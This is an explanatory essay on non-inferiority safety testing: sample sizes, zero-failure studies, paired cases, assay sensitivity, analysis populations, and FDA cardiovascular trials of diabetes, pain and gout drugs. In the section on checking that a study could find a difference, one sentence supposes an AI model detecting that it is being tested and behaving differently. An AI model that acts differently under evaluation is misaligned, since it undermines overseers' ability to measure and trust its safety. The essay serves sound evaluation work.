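The new system passes when d̂ + z_α × SE is below Δ. Suppose both systems really fail at the same rate p. The estimate d̂ then varies around zero with a standard deviation of SE, and the chance of passing is

power = Φ(Δ/SE − z_α)

For 90% power, Δ/SE has to equal z_α + z_β, where z_β is 1.28, the value that a standard normal quantity exceeds 10% of the time. With n trials of each system, SE² = 2p(1 − p)/n. Solving for n gives

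n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ²

With an error rate of 2.5% and 90% power, z_α is 1.96 and the first factor is about 10.5. If p is 4% and Δ is 2 percentage points, the developer needs 10.5 × 0.0768/0.0004, or about 2,000 trials of each system. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of trials. Accepting 80% power would reduce the number to about 1,500 per system, but an equally safe new system would then fail the test one time in five.

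The formula is approximate but usually close. For a 90% survival rate, a 5-point margin, a 5% error rate and 80% power, it gives about 445 patients per group. *artbin*, a program by Abdel Babiker and colleagues at University College London, gives 457 with a more exact method.

If the two systems' true failure rates differ by d, the analyst replaces 2p(1 − p) with p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new), and Δ² with (Δ − d)². The table shows how this changes the required sample size when the old system fails 4% of the time.

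| True failure rate, new system | Trials of each system, Δ = 2 points | Δ = 1 point | Δ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 800 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 4% | 2,000 | 8,100 | 32,000 |
| 5% | 9,000 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Fleming (2008) argues in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that strict margins do not always require huge trials, as some drug companies have claimed they do. In his example, an antibiotic cures 80% of patients. A trial of a new drug needs 300 patients in total with a 15-point margin and 672 with a 10-point margin. But if the new drug's true cure rate is 3 points higher than the old one's, 374 patients are enough for the 10-point margin. The 300-patient trial would have an 18% chance of passing a drug whose cure rate is 10 points lower.

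A sponsor that assumes its new treatment is better when setting the sample size is mostly risking its own money. If Fleming's new drug is only as good as the old one, the trial of 374 has 70% power instead of 90%, but the chance of passing an unacceptable drug is still 2.5%. Few sponsors openly assume an improvement. Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024), in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, found the assumed difference for only 37 of 114 trials. Thirty of these assumed no difference, five assumed the new treatment was slightly worse and two assumed it was slightly better. The trials had a median cost of about £1.8 million and a median target of 720 participants.

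The required sample size also depends on the old system's failure rate, which the developer has to guess. With a margin of 2 points, the study needs about 3,900 trials of each system if that rate is 8%, but only about 520 if it is 1%. With a relative margin of 1.5, a rate of 1% instead raises the requirement from 2,000 to about 8,300. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* recommends specifying a "non-inferiority frontier" in advance, a curve that gives the tolerable margin for each possible failure rate of the old system.

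Regulators disagree about whether to correct a wrong guess about the event rate during a study. The FDA suggests that sponsors watch the overall event rate, without checking which group the events come from, and enlarge the trial if events are too rare. The EMA draft warns that this can substantially raise the Type I error rate of a non-inferiority comparison, and advises against it unless the sponsor uses methods that control that rate. A developer that can easily run more trials can avoid the issue by choosing a sample size for the least favourable failure rate it thinks plausible.

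### Studies with no failures

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the same sample-size formula, but only for event rates that are not close to 0% or 100%. The normal approximation behind the formula becomes unreliable when failures are very rare. If neither system fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval has no width, as though the study had measured the difference exactly.

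The rule of three is a better way to interpret such a result. If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, with a 5% error rate. With a 2.5% error rate, that limit rises to about 0.37%.

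*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that used this rule to assess an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems in such a population, so they also recruited a comparison group.

The rule can also support a non-inferiority claim. The old system's failure rate cannot be below zero, so the difference d cannot exceed the new system's own failure rate. About 37,000 failure-free trials of the new system would therefore rule out an increase of 100 failures per million, at the 2.5% level, however safe the old system was. The same margin needed about 80 million trials of each system when injuries happened in 4% of uses. However, a new system that fails once in 100,000 uses has only about a 69% chance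 of completing 37,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the upper limit from 3.7/n to about 5.6/n.

The result is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators have companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are. The limit also depends on the investigators noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

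### Testing both systems on the same cases

So far, each system has had its own set of trials. If a developer can run both systems on the same cases, neither system can get harder cases by chance. This often makes the estimate more precise.

Let b be the proportion of cases in which only the new system fails and c the proportion in which only the old one fails. Cases where both fail or both succeed contribute nothing to the difference, so d = b − c, and its standard error is

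SE = √[ (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ]

Suppose each system fails in 4% of cases, and in half of those the other system fails too. Then b and c are both 2%, and the developer needs 10.5 × 0.04/0.0004, or about 1,050 cases, to test a margin of 2 points with 90% power. Running both systems on every case takes about 2,100 runs, compared with 4,000 when the two systems get separate cases.

The reduction in sample size depends on how much the two systems' failures overlap. If the systems fail independently, b and c are both 3.84% and the developer still needs about 2,000 cases. A new version of a program probably shares many of the old version's weaknesses, so pairing should help. Pairing is impossible for a treatment that cures patients or permanently injures them, because nobody can return the patient to the starting condition.

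A developer that runs 100 cases ten times each has 1,000 results, but these results can't show how the systems would do on kinds of case that the 100 leave out. Treating them as 1,000 independent trials would usually make the confidence interval too narrow.

### How careless work helps the claim

Random noise makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but mistakes that make the two groups look more alike can make it easier. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", and imagine a trial with randomisation so flawed that half the patients in each group get the new treatment and half get the old one. Both groups then get the same mix of treatments, so the trial will probably "show" non-inferiority however well or badly the new treatment works.

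In a smaller mix-up, where a proportion m of each group gets the other group's system, the expected difference shrinks from d to (1 − 2m)d. The table applies this to a new system that fails 7% of the time, an old one that fails 4% of the time, and a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Share of each group that gets the wrong system | Expected difference, in points | Chance of passing, 2,000 trials of each | Chance of passing, 8,000 trials of each |
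|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 5% | 8% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 79% | over 99.9% |

A larger study is more likely to catch a harmful system as long as the expected difference stays above the margin. If mix-ups pull that difference below the margin, increasing the sample size makes the study more likely to pass the system, because the confidence interval narrows around a value that is too small.

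In medical trials the usual cause is patients who switch treatment. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the Type I error rate can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, with the developer's figures, a system that is worse by exactly 2 points would pass about 8% of the time with 2,000 trials of each system and 10% of each group swapped.

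Weak outcome measures can do as much damage. If the developer's checks catch only half of each system's failures, the true rates of 4% and 7% appear as 2% and 3.5%. The difference shrinks to 1.5 points, and the harmful system passes about 16% of the time with 2,000 trials of each. A relative margin would avoid this problem because the new rate is still 1.75 times the old one, but it is vulnerable to false alarms. If the checks catch every real failure but also flag 5% of successful runs as failures, the ratio falls to about 1.3, while the absolute difference hardly changes.

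Mo and colleagues give examples from medicine. A trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat in intensive care might count deaths from any cause within 30 days, but many patients would die of something else, such as sepsis. A malaria trial might enrol adults in a region where malaria is common, many of whom would recover without treatment. An ineffective drug would then look excellent, although it could often fail in children. A developer makes a similar mistake by testing mostly on cases so easy that neither system is likely to fail.

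Some mistakes make the new product look worse than it is. This may happen when patients in the new group stop treatment because of side effects and take nothing instead. A malaria trial that ends too early favours the drug that stays in the body longer, because that drug delays relapses until after the trial is over. A sponsor therefore cannot assume which side its mistakes will favour, though the common ones tend to hide differences between the treatments.

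### Assay sensitivity and Senn's paradox

Assay sensitivity is the ability of a study to show a difference if one exists. A superiority trial without it will probably fail, which hurts the sponsor, but a non-inferiority trial without it may succeed even if the new product is less safe, which would harm the people who use it.

Since 1985, US regulations have said that when a sponsor wants to show that two drugs are similar, the study report should assess whether the study could have detected a difference. The regulation states that similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo in some conditions, which the FDA says include depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain. In a comparison of harm, similar results can mean that both systems are safe, that both are dangerous, or that the study could not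 detect a difference between them.

Senn (1993), in *Inherent difficulties with active control equivalence studies*, argues that a trial showing similarity cannot prove from its own results that it was "competent", meaning able to find a difference where one exists. The only convincing proof of competence is finding a difference, and a trial that finds one has not shown similarity.

Senn uses a simple probability model to work out the consequences. In one of his examples, half of new treatments are equal to the old one, and there is a 50% chance that a trial of an unequal treatment is competent. A competent trial always finds a real difference, while an incompetent one reports a difference only 5% of the time, the same as when the treatments are equal. Out of 400 such trials:

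- 200 compare equal treatments, and 190 of them report no difference.
- 100 compare unequal treatments competently, and all of them report a difference.
- 100 compare unequal treatments incompetently, and 95 of them report no difference.

Of the 285 trials that report no difference, 190 (two-thirds) compared equal treatments. By contrast, 105 of the 115 trials that report a difference (91%) are right. Making the competent trials larger cannot raise the two-thirds figure, since they already detect every difference. Better reason to believe that a trial was competent would raise it. If the probability that a trial was competent were 90% instead of 50%, about 91% of the reports of no difference would be right.

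Senn concludes that reversing the null hypothesis does not solve the problem. A non-inferiority test has its stated error rate only if the study measures the right difference. Blinding, or hiding from assessors which treatment each patient received, also protects a claim of similarity less well than a claim of difference. A blinded assessor can't deliberately favour one treatment, but can still make the treatments look alike by giving every patient much the same score.

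The paradox applies most strictly to a claim that two treatments are the same. A non-inferiority study can succeed and still find a difference, as the developer's study of 10,000 trials of each system did. That study could evidently detect some failures, but it might still have missed half of them and therefore half of the increase. Senn acknowledges that his model is crude, because it sorts results into "difference" and "no difference" and trials into competent and incompetent. Those simplifications do not affect his point that confidence in a finding of similarity has to come partly from outside the comparison.

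### Checking that the study could have found a difference

One way to get this evidence is to add a third group, which in a drug trial is usually a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the investigators have direct evidence that the trial could detect a difference. The EMA considers this the best design scientifically. Despite the usual ethical objection to placebos, a placebo group may be acceptable if the disease is short-lived or progresses slowly, and patients can switch to an active treatment later.

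For a claim about harm, the third group should use something known to be *more* harmful than the old system. Giving patients a more harmful drug would usually be unethical, but a software developer can test a version with a known defect. Suppose earlier work has shown that the defective version's failure rate is 3 percentage points higher than the old system's. If the study finds a gap of only 1.5 points, and chance can't explain the shortfall, the study is probably missing about half of any real difference.

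The known-worse version has to resemble the problem the developer is worried about. Ideally, it would be worse by about Δ and fail in similar ways. Catching a version that crashes constantly is weak evidence that the study could catch a 2-point rise in subtle errors. Even with a close match, the check can mislead if the new system behaves differently under test, for example because an AI model detects that it is being tested.

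Investigators who have no third group can instead compare their study with earlier ones. The EMA expects sponsors to compare the established drug's results and their variability, the patients' characteristics, the frequency of protocol departures, and the amount of missing data. If the old system failed 4% of the time in earlier studies and only 2% in this one, the developer should find out whether it used easier cases or overlooked failures. A match is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a third group would provide, because both studies could have the same flaw.

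If assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start, the EMA advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group. When a placebo is not feasible, the sponsor may have to show that the new drug is better than the old one. The FDA warns that sponsors usually can't adjust for poor quality after the trial is over.

### Whom to analyse

When some patients do not follow the protocol, the investigators must decide whether to include them. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they took. Randomisation keeps these groups comparable, but patients who switch treatments can make the treatments look more alike than they are. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the protocol. This removes most of the effect of switching, but the patients who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

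Earlier advice was to use both analyses. Slides from EFSPI quote the ICH's statistical guideline, which calls the analysis of everyone randomised "generally not conservative" in a non-inferiority trial. They also quote EMA's *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000), which says the two analyses have equal importance and should lead to similar conclusions.

Agreement between the two does not rule out bias, because both can be biased in the same direction. Mo and colleagues describe a trial in which patients with rheumatoid arthritis were assigned either to continue their drugs or to reduce the dose when the disease was under control. The margin for major flare-ups was 20 percentage points. In the dose-reduction group, 45 of 121 patients stayed on continuous treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. In the continuous group, 9 of 59 reduced their dose because of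 side effects or because their disease was mild.

Both the per-protocol and the intention-to-treat analyses found dose reduction non-inferior, but neither reliably shows what happens to patients who actually reduce their dose. The per-protocol analysis, which estimated a difference of 2 points with an upper limit of 12, had probably excluded many of the sickest patients from the dose-reduction group. The intention-to-treat analysis counted more than a third of that group as reducing their dose when they had not.

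In real trials, too, the intention-to-treat analysis is often stricter than the per-protocol analysis. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021), in *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis*, examined both analyses for 164 comparisons from antibiotic trials. The intention-to-treat analysis gave the less favourable confidence limit in 92 of them (56%). The two analyses led to the same conclusion in 143. In 12, only the per-protocol analysis showed non-inferiority, and in seven, only the intention-to-treat analysis did.

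The usual intention-to-treat analysis was often harder to pass, mostly because it was less precise. Treatment succeeded in a median of 89% of the per-protocol patients but only 44% of those whom that analysis excluded. Including the excluded patients brought the success rate closer to 50%, where results vary most, and so widened the confidence intervals. The estimated differences were about the same in both analyses. These results don't show that intention-to-treat analysis avoids blurring the difference between treatments, and they may not carry over to trials where many patients switch treatments.

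By 2025 the field was moving away from the per-protocol analysis. *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes growing scepticism about this analysis, because it undermines randomisation and because trials define "following the protocol" differently. The European drug industry body EFPIA asked the EMA why one analysis that was sensitive to differences would not be enough. At a September 2025 workshop, Mendolia and Brandau (2025) presented a trial with no planned per-protocol analysis and put a question mark next to "regulatory view".

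The following month, the EMA's draft recommended that sponsors typically include everyone randomised and generally avoid using per-protocol groups by default in either primary or secondary analyses. This would change how many existing trials are judged. Totton and colleagues found that 17 of their 114 trials planned both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses, while 49 planned only an intention-to-treat analysis, which they counted as a weakness under the older advice.

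However, if a patient switches from one of the compared treatments to the other, the draft says the analyst should not simply count what happens afterwards as a result of the original assignment. Extra medication can cause a similar problem, since patients on the less effective drug may take more extra medication and appear to do just as well. The EMA suggests that it may then be better to estimate what would have happened without the extra medication. Such estimates require assumptions. One method gives more weight to patients who followed the protocol but resemble those who did not, and it works only if the investigators have recorded the relevant characteristics. Fleming advises designing and running the trial so that fewer patients switch or drop out.

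### Missing data

Sponsors usually recruit extra patients to allow for dropouts. A trial of a yeast infection treatment, reported in *Impact of vaginal microbiota on the clinical efficacy and long-term recurrence*, needed 127 patients per group and planned for 318 in total, assuming about 20% would drop out. The extra patients make up for the lost precision, but they can't correct the bias that arises if people who drop out do worse than those who stay.

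Some methods of filling in missing results draw them from the same distribution for both groups. If the new treatment is better than the old one, this understates its advantage and makes the test stricter. If the new treatment is worse, this understates the harm. The EMA therefore tells sponsors that they should generally not use these methods in the main analysis. When nobody knows which treatment is better, sponsors should normally choose methods that remain valid if the new one is worse, because that is when a false claim of non-inferiority is most likely. The FDA suggests filling in missing results on the assumption that the new treatment is worse by the non-inferiority margin.

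Suppose the developer runs 2,000 trials of each system and loses the results of 100 trials in each group. Each system fails in 76 of the remaining 1,900, or 4%. Under the FDA's approach, the developer assumes that the old system failed in 4% of its missing trials and the new one in 6%. The estimated difference is then 0.1 points, with an upper limit of about 1.3. The new system passes because this limit is below the margin of 2 points.

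The developer can also work out how many failures among the missing trials would change the verdict. If the old system failed in four of its missing trials, the verdict would change only if the new one failed in at least 19 of its own. That many failures is unlikely if the results were lost because a disk filled up, but quite possible if they are missing because the new system crashed.

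## What drug safety trials have shown

From 2008 to 2020, the FDA asked companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to rule out an increase of a specified size in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The resulting trials are the main evidence on how a fixed margin for harm works when a regulator applies it to a whole class of products.

### The alarm over rosiglitazone

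Companies traditionally won approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered blood sugar, which helps protect patients' eyes, kidneys and nerves. Cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in these patients, but most of the trials were too short, and the patients too healthy, to show much about a drug's effect on it. An FDA background paper (2018) reports 40 cardiovascular events in the original development programme for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. If 38 events were split evenly between patients on a new drug and a control group of the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.5 to 1.9.

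In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug the FDA approved in 1999. They reported that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Other researchers criticised their methods, and that July the FDA's advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market.

The manufacturer was already running a non-inferiority trial, RECORD, which compared adding rosiglitazone to a patient's treatment with adding an older drug. Home, Pocock and colleagues published the results in 2009. The hazard ratio, meaning the rate of events in the rosiglitazone group divided by the rate in the other group, was 0.99 for cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions combined, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.16, inside the margin of 1.20. But for heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63,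 so the trial could not rule out the 43% increase that had caused the alarm. Rosiglitazone also roughly doubled the rate of heart failure.

Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, which gave critics another reason to doubt the trial. The FDA restricted prescriptions in 2010 and asked for an independent re-evaluation of the trial's cardiovascular events. In 2013, after reviewing the results, it said it was much less concerned about heart attacks and lifted the restrictions. By then it had been applying new rules to every other diabetes drug for five years.

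### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3

An FDA advisory committee met in July 2008 to discuss how to assess cardiovascular risk. Most members thought it reasonable to require an upper confidence limit of somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4. The guidance that the FDA issued in December set two limits for the ratio of the new drug's event rate to the control group's:

- Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8.
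- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

A company whose early data ruled out 1.3 could usually skip the second trial. The guidance called for a reassuring estimate as well as a low enough upper limit. An estimated increase of 50% would not be acceptable even if the interval's upper limit was below 1.8. The guidance doesn't derive either limit, though 1.3 is the middle of the committee's range. European regulators updated their guideline in 2012 but set no numerical margins, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015).

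The two limits differ greatly in how much evidence they require. In a trial that measures time to an event, precision depends on the number of events and not directly on the number of patients. With two groups of equal size and D events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√D. The number of events needed to rule out a ratio of M, if the drugs are equally safe, is therefore

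D = 4(z_α + z_β)²/(ln M)²

With a 2.5% error rate and 90% power, this gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. A presentation by the SAS Institute, a statistical software company, reports the same figures. With 611 events, the company passes only if

ln(observed ratio) < ln 1.3 − 1.96 × 2/√611 ≈ 0.104

so the observed ratio has to be below about 1.11. With 122 events and a limit of 1.8, it has to be below about 1.26. The table shows how often drugs with various true effects would pass.

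| True hazard ratio | Passes the 1.8 limit with 122 events | Passes the 1.3 limit with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | over 99% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | under 0.1% |

A drug that raises the risk by 30%, which the second limit treats as unacceptable, would pass the first limit 44% of the time. The FDA was in effect letting patients take a drug while the company collected the evidence needed to tell whether it met the second limit. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the second trial takes place and the regulator is willing to act on the result.

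The 611 events needed for the second limit take about 16,500 patient-years of observation in a population with 3.7 major events per 100 patients per year, and about 61,000 in healthier patients with one event per 100 per year. More observation costs more, so companies had a strong reason to recruit people who already had heart disease, as the guidance encouraged them to do.

### What the diabetes trials found

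By 2018, companies had completed outcome trials under the guidance for eight drugs from three classes. The FDA concluded that none increased the risk of the combined outcome, which was usually cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal stroke, whichever came first. The table gives results for four drugs from one class, the gliptins. The results come from the trial papers and two reviews, *Emerging role of antidiabetic drugs in cardiorenal protection* and *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. All four trials compared the drug with a placebo, and patients in both groups could take other diabetes drugs.

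| Trial | Drug | Patients | Hazard ratio for the combined outcome | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| EXAMINE | alogliptin | 5,380 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| TECOS | sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| CARMELINA | linagliptin | 6,979 | 1.02 | 1.17 |

All four easily passed the non-inferiority test. EXAMINE needed far fewer patients than SAVOR-TIMI 53 because it recruited people who had been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina within the previous three months. About 11.5% of them had another major cardiovascular event over a median follow-up of 18 months. A trial like this reaches the required number of events quickly, but its results may not apply to healthier patients who will take the drug for decades.

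Some companies went beyond the requirement and looked for a benefit. SAVOR-TIMI 53 was planned to enrol 12,000 patients and collect 1,040 events, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an 18% reduction in risk. *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* describes how the investigators added about 4,500 patients when events came in too slowly. Saxagliptin showed no reduction, but drugs from other classes did. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide, was designed only to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval and was planned around a minimum of 122 events, yet it found a statistically significant reduction. *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) reports that findings like these led the FDA to approve empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death in patients with type 2 diabetes.

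### Heart failure in SAVOR-TIMI 53

The trial that cleared saxagliptin on the combined outcome also found that the drug increased hospital admissions for heart failure. Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013), in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, report that 613 patients on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo had a main-outcome event over a median of 2.1 years. But 289 patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.51, so saxagliptin would have failed if the FDA had applied the 1.3 limit to heart failure admissions alone.

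The main outcome could not show this because it did not include heart failure. A wider secondary outcome did include it, along with unstable angina and procedures to reopen blocked arteries, and its ratio was still only 1.02. When one component of a combined outcome makes up a share s of the events and the drug multiplies that component by r, leaving the rest unchanged, the ratio for the whole is roughly

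R = 1 + s(r − 1)

Heart failure made up about 16% of the placebo group's events when the components are added together, so a 27% increase in heart failure would raise the combined ratio only to about 1.04. Patients on saxagliptin also had slightly fewer artery procedures (423 compared with 459), which offset some of the increase.

The same formula shows how serious a harm the combined outcome could hide. Suppose deaths make up a fifth of the combined outcome and a drug raises them by half. The combined ratio is then 1.10, and the drug has about a 54% chance of passing the 1.3 limit with 611 events. Regulators use combined outcomes because they supply enough events to test. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* confirms that the diabetes trials had good power for the combined outcome but not for all of its parts.

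Scirica and colleagues had not expected the heart failure result and warned that it might be a false positive because they had tested many outcomes. The p-value was 0.007. Multiplying it by 11, the number of clinical outcomes in their main table, is a common and cautious correction and gives about 0.08. The other evidence is mixed. EXAMINE found a similar increase that was not statistically significant, but the trial was shorter. A later analysis of SAVOR-TIMI 53 found that the extra risk faded 10 to 11 months after patients joined.

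The correction for multiple tests guards against false alarms, but not against missing a real harm. Even if chance produced some of the increase, the trial gives no grounds for concluding that saxagliptin is as safe as a placebo with respect to heart failure. *Impact of DPP-4 Inhibitors in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus and Heart Failure* reports that regulators responded by advising caution with saxagliptin in patients with heart failure.

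### Why the FDA withdrew the limits

In October 2018 the FDA asked the same advisory committee whether it should keep the requirement. The case for dropping it was that no trial had found the harm it was meant to catch. The four gliptin trials in the table above enrolled about 43,500 patients, and all four ratios were close to 1. The alarm over rosiglitazone had also faded. Committee members wanted the FDA to base post-approval requirements on warning signs from each drug's development programme, instead of treating every drug alike.

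Defenders of the guidance could point to how little anyone had known before it. There were 1,222 cardiovascular events in SAVOR-TIMI 53, compared with 40 in saxagliptin's original programme. Scirica and colleagues note that pooled results from the small early trials had suggested that saxagliptin reduced cardiovascular risk, but the large trial contradicted them. Lisa Yanoff, who then headed the FDA's diabetes division, said the trials had given reassuring information for millions of patients. Without the guidance, companies would also have had less reason to run the trials that revealed the benefits of empagliflozin and liraglutide.

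The lack of a detected increase in risk among eight drugs is weaker evidence against the requirement than it may seem. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, if 31% of new diabetes drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 5% of the time. The eight drugs also came from only three classes, so they were not fully independent. And companies may have abandoned riskier drugs early because they knew a trial was coming, in which case the lack of detected increases is partly a result of the requirement. The completed trials can't show how often this happened.

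FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft guidance published in March of that year, replaced the limits with minimum amounts of exposure to the drug:

- at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more
- at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease and 600 over the age of 65, with some overlap allowed.

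The FDA explained that none of the trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by blocked blood supply. That category does not include heart failure. The draft partly reflects this, since it reports that the committee wanted cardiovascular safety data on more than blocked arteries.

The new approach specifies how many patients a company must study, but not how large an increase in harm the company must rule out. Suppose the new drug and control groups each contribute 4,000 patient-years, with one major event per 100 patient-years. The trials would then record about 80 events. If the drug were as safe as the control, the company would have about a 75% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8 and about a 22% chance of ruling out 1.3. The evidence before approval would therefore be somewhat weaker than under the old first limit, and usually no second trial would follow.

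The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance when it published the draft, without waiting for a final version, according to the Federal Register notice. The 1.8 and 1.3 limits therefore no longer apply to diabetes drugs in general. The draft is non-binding and was open for comment until June 2020. Under it, the FDA can still ask for enough events to "exclude a meaningful degree of risk" when a particular drug raises a concern.

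### Trials of three other drugs

Two teams studying febuxostat, a drug for gout, adopted the 1.3 limit from the diabetes guidance, and one explicitly justified it by regulatory precedent. The guidance had not derived that number from the harm to patients, and using it for a different disease did not make it better justified.

The table compares four trials of three drugs. Each trial measured a combined outcome of cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal stroke, and CARES also counted urgent artery procedures for unstable angina.

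| Trial | Comparison | Who was blinded | Limit | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECISION | celecoxib with naproxen | patients, doctors and assessors | 1.33 | 0.93 (0.76–1.13) | celecoxib stayed on sale |
| CARES | febuxostat with allopurinol | patients, doctors and assessors | 1.3 | 1.03 (upper limit 1.23) | regulators warned of extra deaths |
| FAST | febuxostat with allopurinol | assessors only | 1.3 | 0.85 (0.70–1.03) | the extra deaths did not recur |
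| ORAL Surveillance | tofacitinib with TNF inhibitors | assessors only | 1.8 | 1.33 (0.91–1.94) | the FDA restricted three drugs |

The CARES investigators used a one-sided interval, adjusted for their interim analyses. The FAST figures cover only the time patients were taking their assigned drug.

### Celecoxib: when most patients stop treatment

Celecoxib belongs to a group of painkillers designed to be gentler on the stomach. The maker of rofecoxib, a related drug, withdrew it in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial showed that it caused cardiovascular harm. The FDA let celecoxib stay on the market but required a safety trial. In that trial, PRECISION, Nissen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 24,081 arthritis patients at increased cardiovascular risk to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen.

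The original plan required an estimated ratio of no more than 1.12 and an upper limit below 1.33, both among all patients as assigned and among patients while on treatment. Recruitment was slow, events were rare, and more patients stopped their drugs than expected. After consulting the FDA, the investigators cut the power from 90% to 80% and raised the on-treatment limit to 1.40.

This change made no difference to the result for celecoxib, whose on-treatment upper limit was 1.15 against naproxen. But ibuprofen, which was also compared with naproxen, passed only because of the change. Its on-treatment ratio was 1.12, with an upper limit of 1.40, which just met the new criteria but exceeded the original limit of 1.33.

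Over the ten years of the trial, 68.8% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug and 27.4% left follow-up. On average, they took the drug for 20 months of the 34 for which investigators followed them. Suppose that a painkiller raised the event rate by a third while patients took it and had no effect afterwards. Spread over the whole follow-up, the ratio would be about

1 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 1.2

With the 389 events in the celecoxib and naproxen groups combined, the chance of passing the 1.33 limit would rise from 2.5% to about 17%.

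The on-treatment analysis is meant to catch a harm that this dilution hides. It counted events up to 30 days after a patient stopped the drug, so it would miss a harm that took longer to appear. It could also mislead if patients stopped because they were becoming ill. Nissen and colleagues found similar results in both analyses and concluded that patients stopping treatment probably had not changed the main finding. They were less confident about patients who had left the trial altogether. The pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald titled his editorial on the trial "Imprecision", according to a reference list from the American College of Cardiology.

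The trial also found that serious stomach and bowel problems were less common on celecoxib (1.1% of patients) than on naproxen (1.5%), a benefit to weigh against any remaining risk. But most patients took no more than 200 milligrams of celecoxib a day, so the result is not evidence that higher doses are safe.

### Febuxostat: a passed test and more deaths

Early trials of febuxostat suggested slightly more cardiovascular events than with allopurinol, the standard gout drug, so the FDA required a larger trial. That trial, CARES, enrolled 6,190 patients with both gout and cardiovascular disease. *Cardiovascular Safety of Febuxostat or Allopurinol in Patients with Gout* (2018) reports events in 335 patients on febuxostat and 321 on allopurinol, a result that met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

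Yet 134 patients on febuxostat died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 100 on allopurinol. The ratio was 1.34 (interval 1.03 to 1.73) for cardiovascular deaths and 1.22 (interval 1.01 to 1.47) for deaths from any cause. The combined outcome gave a non-fatal heart attack the same weight as a death, and counted only the first event for each patient. If someone had a non-fatal stroke and later died of heart disease, the combined count therefore included the stroke but not the death.

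The FDA had seen this pattern before in the ACCORD trial, which its 2018 paper lists among the findings that raised concern about diabetes treatment. Patients whose doctors lowered their blood sugar intensively had slightly fewer combined events than other patients (352 compared with 371), but more of them died (257 compared with 203). The 2008 guidance nevertheless set no separate limit for deaths.

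CARES could easily have ended before the result for deaths became clear. At an interim analysis in April 2016, the upper limit for the combined outcome was 1.23, and the plan was to stop the trial once it fell below 1.3. But the independent monitoring board noticed that results for deaths differed between the analysis of all patients and the analysis of patients on treatment, and recommended continuing until the trial had the planned 624 events.

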